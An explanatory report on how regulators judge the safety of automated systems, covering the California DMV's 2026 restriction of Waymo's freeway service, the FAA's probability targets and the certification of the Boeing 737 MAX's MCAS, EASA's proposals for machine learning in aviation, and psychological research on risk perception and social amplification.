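California's approval standard is as general as Britain's. Under California DMV rules adopted in April 2026, the department approves a deployment application if the company has filed the required documents and tested enough to satisfy officials that its system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". According to Inside Global Tech, a legal commentary site, the rules don't define "unreasonable risk".

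The DMV left the choice of methods to the companies. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* recognises that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so each company has to explain in its safety case which standards and methods it applied. The company submits a description of how the evidence supports the case but can keep most of the evidence, which the department notes may be "highly technical and voluminous". The regulation thus allows what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption, because officials receive the company's inferences and only some of the evidence behind them. Officials can bring in outside experts to review the case and demand more information about particular incidents.

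The rules contain one number for approval, a minimum number of test miles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a press release, gives the minimum for cars as 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Those miles show that a company has some experience on the road, but they are far too few to measure a crash rate. Even 100,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above about 30 per million miles, roughly eight times the human rate that Waymo uses.

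For years, companies also reported every "disengagement" to the DMV, meaning each time a test driver or the system switched off the automated mode. A cautious company whose drivers intervened at the slightest doubt would report more disengagements than a careless one. The DMV concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. It now asks instead for reports of system failures that force a driver to take over.

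Companies with a deployment permit must also report their mileage every quarter. For California, at least, this partly addresses the complaint by Teoh and colleagues that only Waymo's crash rate can be calculated. But the rule requires each vehicle's total miles without a breakdown by type of road, so officials could not use these reports to calculate a crash rate for freeways.

### From the May incursions to the November ban

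Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. NHTSA cited 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into roadworks in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Elliot Slade, a Bay Area passenger, wrote on 19 May that his car had "blasted through cones" on a closed freeway and sped away from the police, and concluded that the cars were "not ready for highways" (SFist, 2026).

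The DMV says restrictions and corrective actions followed incursions on 18 May. Waymo itself paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In June it recalled thousands of robotaxis, which meant changing their software. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, citing TechCrunch, gives two causes for the Bay Area cases. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, while others entered the closed lanes because the software gave priority to avoiding another hazard. These faults need different repairs, because better recognition of construction zones would not stop a car that recognises the zone but enters it to avoid something else.

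Waymo said it had updated the software and made other improvements, and it began restoring freeway rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage, which spread widely online, of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

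The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, and the public learned of it on 17 November. The restriction covers the deployment and driverless testing permits and applies to every freeway in the state (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The company said the Route 101 incident had involved no collisions or injuries and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

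Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. The DMV will review the evidence but has given no timeline for its decision.

The British draft would cover both failures. Its first principle includes obeying temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and its eighth concerns the emergency services. An examiner applying those principles could have failed the car for how it drove on Route 101 or Interstate 280 without knowing its crash rate.

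### What "imminent hazard" means in the rules

In California, if the department finds that a company's operations pose an unreasonable risk, it gives 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes the permit. If it finds an "imminent hazard", it can act at once. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The hearing officer is the department's director or a department employee whom the director appoints.

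The enforcement sections set no crash rate, probability or number of incidents at which a hazard becomes imminent, and they do not require a collision. The rules on urgent requests for information list running a red light, along with crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, as examples of events that may justify a short deadline. The department can also ask questions because of a credible report on a "publicly accessible platform", which plainly covers a video on social media.

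The DMV therefore had to judge whether the cars were likely to hurt someone on a freeway soon if nothing changed. Waymo's 82% figure covers only surface streets, so it was almost no help in making that judgment.

A freeway crash rate might not have helped much either. Suppose one in every 200 incursions into a construction zone ends with a car hitting a worker (an invented figure). After 13 incursions, there would still be a 94% chance that no worker had been hit. Thirteen incursions in two months is 78 a year, and a fleet ten times larger would have 780, enough to hit about four workers a year. The crash record would show no clear sign of a hazard like this while the fleet was small, and the first clear sign would be an injury.

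### Overreaction or early warning

The DMV's November order may have been a response to vivid events. Its public statement doesn't give the number of freeway miles driven, so outsiders can't tell whether the incursions into closed lanes were frequent. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but the department published no comparison with them. The traffic break was a single event, yet KQED reported that the DMV's spokesman said it contributed to the order. By then, a great many people had seen the video.

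The restriction also creates risks that the department didn't weigh in its statement. Some passengers will take longer trips on surface streets, where fatal crashes are more common per mile than on freeways. Others will use the freeway with a human driver, who may be more likely to crash than Waymo. These effects aren't zero, but they won't appear on video, and nobody has enough freeway data to add them up.

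The other reading is that the DMV acted on an early warning rather than waiting for a crash rate, which would have come too late. The department's stated reason is that the cars entered construction zones in the spring and did so again after the company changed the software. Even one event can be strong evidence when it tests a specific claim. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose officials thought in July that the repair had an 80% chance of having worked. Suppose also that a successful repair would leave a 5% chance of another such incursion by early November, and a failed one an 80% chance. Out of 100 such repairs, 80 would work and four of those would still be followed by an incursion, while 20 would fail and 16 of those would be followed by one. An incursion would therefore raise the chance that the repair had failed from 20% to 16 in 20, or 80%. With numbers like these, someone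 who started out fairly confident in Waymo could reasonably have changed their mind on 5 November.

The cars also share their software. We learn little about other drivers when one person ignores a row of cones, but when three Waymo cars enter the same closure, they probably do so for the same reason, and every other car in the fleet may have the same fault. The three entries shouldn't be counted as independent failures, but they make a random lapse by one car a much less likely explanation.

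The early-warning reading fits the construction zones better. The DMV did not keep Waymo off freeways after May, and it issued the new order after a repair had apparently failed. It also did not restrict the city service, although a department acting mainly on public alarm might have gone further. The traffic break is harder to defend on the same grounds, because it was a different kind of mistake with no published history. The two incidents came a day apart, and outsiders cannot tell whether the closure alone would have led to the order or whether the department would have acted so quickly without the video.

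### Cruise and the value of a narrow restriction

California took a more drastic step in October 2023, when the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. By 2026 Cruise had lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human driver, according to a California Assembly document. Waymo still has both permits and is barred from only one kind of road.

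The department's remedies had changed in between. The older rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, provided for suspending or revoking a deployment permit. The April 2026 regulations also let the department impose targeted restrictions on a fleet's size, hours, area, road types or weather conditions. The DMV announced that power on 28 April, less than three weeks before the May incursions.

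A regulator can act on less evidence when a narrower remedy is available. Under the same expected-harm formula used for approvals, an official should act when the probability that a hazard is real exceeds R/(A + R), where A is the harm from ignoring a real hazard and R is the harm from acting on a false alarm. If acting means closing the whole service, and a needless closure would be as harmful as an unaddressed hazard, the threshold is 50%. If the official can close only the freeways, and doing so needlessly would cause a tenth as much harm, the threshold drops to about 9%. The same incursions could then justify a freeway ban but be far too little evidence for a full suspension.

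Less disruptive restrictions are also easier to leave in place. The 2026 rules require the DMV to lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has fixed the deficiencies, but they set no numerical threshold or deadline for that decision. Waymo may be able to show that its cars handled thousands of simulated closures correctly, but the DMV has not said how many would be enough, or how it would count a car that stopped safely in a live lane because it could not identify the route marked by the cones. Waymo's passenger service will stay off freeways until the DMV settles these questions.

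## How aviation regulators use probability targets, and what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

Britain's transport department rejected a numerical target for self-driving vehicles, but aviation regulators have used numerical limits for decades. Since 1982 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has published limits on how often a failure may occur per flight hour, with stricter limits for failures that could do more harm. Europe uses the same limits. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this scheme in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people aboard, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed their noses down.

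### Severity classes and allowed probabilities

Engineers first list an aircraft's failure conditions, the states that a breakdown or a mistake could put it in, and sort them into classes by their effects. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets a limit for each class on the average probability of a failure condition per flight hour.

The last column of the table shows how many times one failure condition would occur over the life of the 737 MAX fleet if its probability were exactly at the limit. In 2018 the FAA expected 4,800 aircraft and a life of 30 years. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, about eight hours a day, the fleet's total is 432 million flight hours.

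| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Occurrences in 432 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 432,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 4,320 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 43 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 0.43 |

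Catastrophic conditions must also meet a second rule, that no single failure may cause one, however unlikely that failure is.

The one-in-a-billion limit goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems. It therefore wanted fewer than one system-caused accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every catastrophic condition to check that total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 of them and gave each an equal share:

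10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The accident rate came from experience, but the figure of 100 conditions was a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 300 conditions could meet the limit for each one and still have three times the intended accident rate. The FAA has kept the number anyway. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply it to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas.

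The numerical limit is also less strict than the FAA's wording, which requires that a catastrophic condition be "not anticipated to occur" during the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. A condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.43 times over the MAX fleet's life, which gives it about a 35% chance of happening at least once. The FAA does not treat these limits as accident-rate goals, and an aircraft that meets them can still fail certification if experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen.

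Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours by observation. Zero failures in n hours rules out only rates above about 3/n, so confirmation would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 200 years of flying by all 4,800 aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and independently of each other, the chance that both fail in the same one-hour flight is 1 in 10 billion. If one patch of ice can disable both sensors, that answer could be wrong by a factor of thousands, so the FAA tells engineers to treat multiple failures as a single failure unless they can show that the failures are independent.

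This approach has a very good overall safety record. The FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), testimony to Congress two months after the second crash, reports one passenger death on US commercial airlines in ten years and more than 90 million flights. The FAA credits such results to fail-safe design and engineering judgement as much as to probability targets.

### Why software gets no failure probability

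Engineers can count how often sensors fail from wear or bird strikes. A software error, by contrast, is in every copy of the software from the first flight and has no effect until particular inputs trigger it. *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the FAA guidance in force when the agency certified the MAX, states that it is not feasible to assess how many software errors remain after design and testing, or of what kind.

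The FAA therefore asks for rigorous software development instead of a failure probability. Developers must define what the software has to do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The more severe the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be. This makes the severity class even more important for software than for hardware, because there is no failure rate that might reveal a mistake in the class. Software that meets its requirements perfectly can still be dangerous if a requirement is wrong. For example, a program designed to act on one sensor's readings will still act on them when the sensor is broken.

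The FAA doesn't assign a probability to pilot error. If the crew can recognise a failure, and responding to it doesn't overload them, the safety analysis may assume that they respond correctly.

### How MCAS passed certification

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled near a stall. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS read only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots disabled it.

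According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted activation of the MCAS flight-control software as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. Boeing expected pilots to treat it as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they already trained for. FAA guidance gave pilots four seconds to recognise and react to one. In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but has found no record of telling the FAA.

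The argument for the rating was circular. Boeing could give MCAS a low hazard rating because it assumed pilots would step in, and the low rating meant the system didn't need a second sensor, which left the pilots as the only backup. After the first crash, a Boeing official told the pilots' union at American Airlines that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". But the pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked the FAA for permission to leave it out, about three hours after Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS much more powerful. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

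MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. The redesign raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees and let the system act at low speed too. Boeing didn't redo its failure analysis, and the hazard assessment still described the old limits. Boeing also judged repeated unwanted activations to be no worse than a single one.

Boeing calculated the probability that one sensor would fail and the second would then give false data. It found this extremely improbable and accepted it without a simulator test. It also identified the simpler case of false data from one sensor but, relying on engineering judgement, didn't analyse it. This simpler failure was the more common one. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s of damage to these sensors on US aircraft by birds, jetways and other ground equipment.

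Several Boeing engineers came close to identifying the problem. One asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, another engineer wrote that a pilot could fight the system and end up badly out of trim, but the engineer didn't think this was a safety matter. Participants in a review meeting that month decided against a redesign.

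The FAA gave MCAS little attention because Boeing presented it as an addition to an existing trim system that would act only in rare conditions. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, where authorised employees act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving two safety analyses that covered MCAS, then delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. During certification it wrote 88 issue papers on particular features of the aircraft, none specifically about MCAS.

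A catastrophic rating for an MCAS failure would have triggered the single-failure rule, which would have forbidden a design that depended on one sensor without anyone calculating a probability. The FAA would also have expected a detailed safety analysis. Boeing already had a better design on an Air Force tanker, where a version of MCAS used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

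After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA both concluded that the certification had broken no rules. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that the reliance on one sensor did not seriously concern him because the flight deck's design assumes that pilots will intervene. Aircraft do depend on pilots in many emergencies, but his argument needs evidence that pilots will intervene in time, and evidence from Boeing's own simulator suggested that they might not.

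### The estimate of 15 more crashes

The first crash, of Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia, killed 189 people on 29 October 2018. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to handle the failure. FlightGlobal reports that the agency completed its standard risk estimate for aircraft already in service on 3 December. The estimate predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over the fleet's life if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The House Transportation Committee puts the deaths from those accidents at more than 2,900.

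The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The committee puts the fleet's life at 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at about 45. The FAA also assumed that a crash would kill everyone aboard and five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft. Its most important assumption was that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the other 99 would have to react within ten seconds. A reaction time of about ten seconds had been too slow for Boeing's test pilot.

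The predicted number of crashes is proportional to the FAA's guess that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If every failed response ends in a crash, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 false activations over the fleet's life. If the FAA had assumed that one crew in ten would fail, it would have predicted 154 crashes. The FAA was using a kind of probability that its own certification guidance calls infeasible to estimate, and the directive was supposed to make that probability small.

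The estimate of fifteen crashes over 30 years looks much less alarming over a few months. For a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, it comes to one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If the fleet kept growing at that winter's pace, the MAX would fly about 270 aircraft-years before then, with roughly a 3% chance of another crash. Officials who expected a repair within months may well have seen the risk that way. But the estimated crash rate was still about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic condition, and at nearly 190 deaths per crash, a 3% chance amounts to five or six expected deaths.

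Aerospace America reported that the FAA defended itself by saying it believed the directive was enough. Bahrami also told the committee's staff that work on the redesign had started right after the first accident. But the estimate of 15 crashes without the redesign already took the directive into account. In the meantime, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, taking the fleet to 387.

Staff presented the estimate on 11 December 2018 to a review board at the FAA's Seattle certification office. The House Transportation Committee couldn't find out who else saw it because the FAA refused to answer. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". A year after the presentation, Bahrami said he wasn't familiar with the estimate's details. This looks like an extreme case of uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on a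 conclusion without the evidence.

The estimate became public at a hearing on 11 December 2019. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, asked why the FAA hadn't grounded the aircraft, and said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, said the agency hadn't known the root cause at the time. He later acknowledged in written answers that it had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS. Marco Eagle reported that Dickson also called the estimated risk "unacceptable" but pointed out that the agency had acted on it.

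### The grounding in March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The next day the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. By 12 March authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening Dan Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said a review of the available data showed "no systemic performance issues" and that no other authority had provided data to justify a grounding.

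On the morning of 13 March, Boeing called Bahrami and showed him the overlaid tracks of the two flights, which matched. Investigators had also found a part from the wing flaps in the retracted position, and MCAS works only when the flaps are up. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and said they had to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m., and was the last civil aviation authority to ground the plane. The order cited the new evidence from the site and satellite data. In the House Transportation Committee's account of those three days, nobody brought up the December estimate.

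The one-in-a-billion limit could have helped on the first day. If all 387 aircraft had flown 3,000 hours a year since the MAX entered service in May 2017, they would have flown 2.1 million hours in total. That is an overestimate, because many were only months old. A catastrophic condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.002 times in that many hours, and the two crashes were more than 900 times that number. Even if all 100 catastrophic conditions in the Concorde calculation had been exactly at their limits, the expected number of occurrences would be only 0.2, and the chance of two or more would be about 2%.

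These calculations cover only system failures, so before 13 March the FAA could reasonably say it didn't know whether the crashes had a common cause. Bad weather or pilot error might have explained the second one. Even so, two crashes in so few flight hours, both minutes after take-off, were strong evidence that something had gone wrong in the certification. By the FAA's own December estimate, the chance of a second MCAS crash between the two dates was only about 1%. With a crew failure rate of one in ten it would have been 11%, and with one in two about 45%. Once the cause was clear, the second crash was also evidence against the assumed crew failure rate of one in 100.

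The main difference between the regulators was that the FAA let the aircraft fly until it had data that justified grounding it, while others grounded it before they had that data. By the expected-harm formula, even a modest chance that the crashes had a common cause justified grounding, because a needless grounding of a few days would have cost airlines money and stranded passengers, while a missed fault could have killed another planeload of people.

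### The reviews and the 2020 law

The House committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But reviews outside the committee support its main findings about the certification. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would act only in limited conditions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an outside panel, found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups within the FAA in fragments, and that Boeing hadn't updated its certification plans after the redesign. The panel thought an issue paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

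The House Transportation Committee concluded that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". Another possible view is that the scheme was sound and Boeing supplied the wrong inputs. Later changes fit this view better. In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. When the FAA rewrote its guidance in 2024, it added the separate "hazardous" class, which Europe already had, but kept the one-in-a-billion figure.

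The new guidance is stricter about relying on pilots. A manufacturer that counts on the crew has to verify that they will notice the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. It also has to consider what happens if they act late or not at all. Crew action shouldn't replace proper system design. The FAA still doesn't ask for a probability of crew error, so this part of the analysis relies on judgement by pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists, and on simulator tests in complex cases. If the manufacturer reports a ten-second response like the one in 2012, it would now be hard to leave out of the file.

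### Approving machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning makes the software problem harder. Conventional assurance begins with a list of requirements and traces the design back to them, but nobody writes down the rules that a trained model follows. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) explains that a model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and learning process, so it proposes requiring evidence about these as well. Developers would have to show that their data are representative, that the model performs well on cases it hasn't seen, and that it tolerates disturbances. They would also have to monitor the system in use for declining performance.

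Unlike conventional software, a learned model has an error rate that developers can measure on test data. But confirming that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion independent test cases without an error, so a model whose errors could be catastrophic would need another safeguard, such as an independent check that catches its mistakes. EASA applies similar reasoning to the AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

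EASA also sorts AI by the role left to people. At level 0 the AI only gathers and analyses information, and at level 1 it assists a person. At level 2 it takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. A low level doesn't mean a failure would be minor, since a level 1 system that gives a pilot false information at a bad moment could still contribute to a catastrophe.

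EASA published its first formal proposal on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and that a second one, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules of each branch of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency also wants to allow "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and took comments until 12 August. EASA can grant approvals before this work is finished, because it was already applying its earlier guidance to certification projects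 through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design.

In the United States, the 2024 guidance would raise the same difficulty for an applicant with a learned model. The FAA expects developers of complex systems to identify all the requirements and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure would be more severe. That is hard when developers trained a function because they couldn't specify it.

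Level 2 most closely resembles the arrangement that failed on the MAX, an automatic system with a person as its backup. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and wants regulators to ask whether a person could realistically perform the role in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. For MCAS, that would have meant asking whether a crew that had never heard of the system could diagnose the problem within a few seconds while other alarms were going off.

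## Why equally deadly risks are judged differently

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, about as many as die on American roads in three days. Aviation authorities grounded the aircraft worldwide, but road deaths on that scale do not lead authorities to close the roads. There were sound engineering reasons for part of this difference, because the crashes happened within very few flight hours and had a cause that Boeing could repair. But people also react differently to hazards that kill at similar rates, and psychologists have studied why since the 1970s.

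### What people mean by "risky"

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, compared the death rates of common activities with their benefits. He concluded that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives that bring the same benefit. His method assumed that society had found about the right balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* how doubts about such assumptions led researchers to ask people directly about risks.

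For *Rating the Risks* (1979), the same three psychologists asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The groups were members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, members of a business club, and risk experts. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest from there, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the club members ranked it eighth. The experts rated it much less risky than the lay groups did, but rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier.

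The researchers then compared these ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the items. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that the death estimates account for, about 85% for the experts and 25% to 38% for the lay groups.

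Lay people misjudge how many deaths some risks cause, but this can't fully explain why they judge equally deadly risks differently. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that respondents thought murder killed about as many Americans as strokes, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. But the respondents usually knew which causes of death were the most and least common, and lay estimates of annual deaths were closer to the technical estimates than lay ratings of "risk" were. For the lay groups, "risky" therefore also meant something other than deaths per year.

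Respondents judged risk partly by how bad they thought things could get. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. A government study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to one against it in any given year.

### Dread risk and unknown risk

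The four groups also rated each hazard on nine scales: whether people take the risk by choice, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how far people can control it, how new it is, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, whether people think about it calmly or with dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

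Many of the nine ratings were correlated. If people saw a risk as voluntary, for example, they usually also saw it as controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical method, looks for a few weighted sums of the scales that reproduce most of these correlations, much as a teacher might replace marks in algebra, geometry and trigonometry with one mark for mathematics. Two sums were enough here. The researchers chose a name for each sum by looking at which scales had the most weight in it, so the names are interpretations.

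They called one of them dread risk, the degree to which people see a hazard as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. The other is unknown risk, the degree to which a hazard seems new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. Each hazard's scores on the two place it on a map. The table gives examples from each corner, taken from a later and larger set of hazards.

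| | Low dread | High dread |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | bicycles, cars, power mowers, pleasure boats | coal mining, dams, nerve gas, commercial aviation |
| Poorly known | microwave ovens, antibiotics, contraceptives, water chlorination | nuclear reactors, radioactive waste, DNA technology, satellites |

Dread matters most to lay people. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier they think it is and the more they want strict regulation to reduce the risk. Experts' ratings of risk had no relation to any of the nine scales. X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation and, according to *Facts vs. Fears*, carry similar risks, yet people dread only nuclear power. Slovic and his co-authors suspect that nuclear weapons are the reason, though they didn't test this.

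### Accidents as warnings

Some planners model society's reaction to an accident as Nᵅ, where N is the number of deaths and an α above 1 gives extra weight to large accidents. With α at 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. When N is 0, the formula gives zero for any such α. But the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which caused no immediate deaths, led to stricter rules, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and nearly ruined the nuclear industry's prospects in the United States.

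Slovic's explanation, published in *Science* in 1987, is that people treat an accident as information about the future. He called this its signal value. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives his examples. A train wreck that kills many people causes little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains and the wreck reveals nothing new about them. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory can cause great alarm, because people take it to mean that the operators don't understand or control what they are doing.

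Two small experiments support the idea. In the first, 21 women rated ten hypothetical accidents. Some were uninformative, such as a bus skidding on ice, and others pointed to a wider problem, such as a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model. The women's ratings of suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be and how much effort should go into preventing a repeat rose with how informative the accident was and were unrelated to the number of deaths.

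In the second experiment, 78 students considered an accident killing one or two people for each of 30 hazardous activities, and rated how much each accident would serve as a warning. These ratings correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. Since 0.58² and 0.71² add up to almost 0.92², the two factors seem to contribute separately. A hazard can alarm people because they dread it or because they don't understand it, and nuclear reactors and DNA technology score highly on both.

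It can be reasonable to react to an accident's signal value. A crash caused by ice on one road isn't evidence about other buses, but a steering fault is in every car of that model. The three Waymo cars on Route 101 were the same kind of warning. People misjudge signal value when they assume a fault is shared because they don't know the technology well enough to rule that out.

### How a crash becomes a crisis

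Kasperson and colleagues describe the social amplification of risk, the process by which people and institutions strengthen or weaken the perceived size of a risk as they pass on information about it after an event. The term comes from communications theory, in which each relay between a source and a receiver drops some parts of a message, strengthens others and sends out a new version. In social amplification, the relays, which the researchers call "stations", include the scientists who assess the risk, public agencies, the news media, campaign groups and friends.

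Suppose a driverless taxi turns right at night and breaks a cyclist's leg. The company first files a report with the federal regulator, and its crash rate barely changes.

Suppose a self-driving car and a cyclist collide at a junction, a bystander films it, and reporters choose the film over the crash rate. Kasperson and colleagues list four features of information that can amplify a risk: its volume, whether people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. The film is dramatic, and it runs for days. The company says the cyclist had no lights and a cycling group says she did, which leaves viewers less sure that anybody understands what the car did. A headline uses the word "robot", which connects the collision to broader ideas about robots.

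People then interpret the story using rules of thumb, such as judging crashes to be common because one is easy to picture. Cyclists, taxi drivers and the company's supporters take sides, and their positions harden. Viewers ask whether every car in the fleet has the same blind spot, a question about the crash's signal value. Some start to avoid the cars altogether because of stigma, a negative image that makes people keep away from a place or technology.

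People's reactions to a crash have secondary effects. Bookings fall, the city council holds a hearing, the insurer asks for a higher premium and the state demands data. Each of these is news, so the process can repeat and affect companies that had nothing to do with the crash. In a real case from the 1980s, Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%.

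The reaction can also increase the physical risk. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though shutdown and startup are the riskiest stages of operation. If our cyclist's neighbours switch from driverless taxis to human drivers who crash more, their reaction will cause more crashes.

Information can also make a risk seem smaller, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples include smoking, radon gas in houses and driving without a seat belt. Human drivers also injure cyclists, but few of those crashes make the news beyond the neighbourhood. Distortion can begin before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency, under public pressure about food and water, concentrated on those two routes when it assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide. It knew that leaded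 gasoline was also a significant source of exposure, but from the start the public heard only about tainted food and water, not about exposure through the air.

### How safe is safe enough for a driverless car

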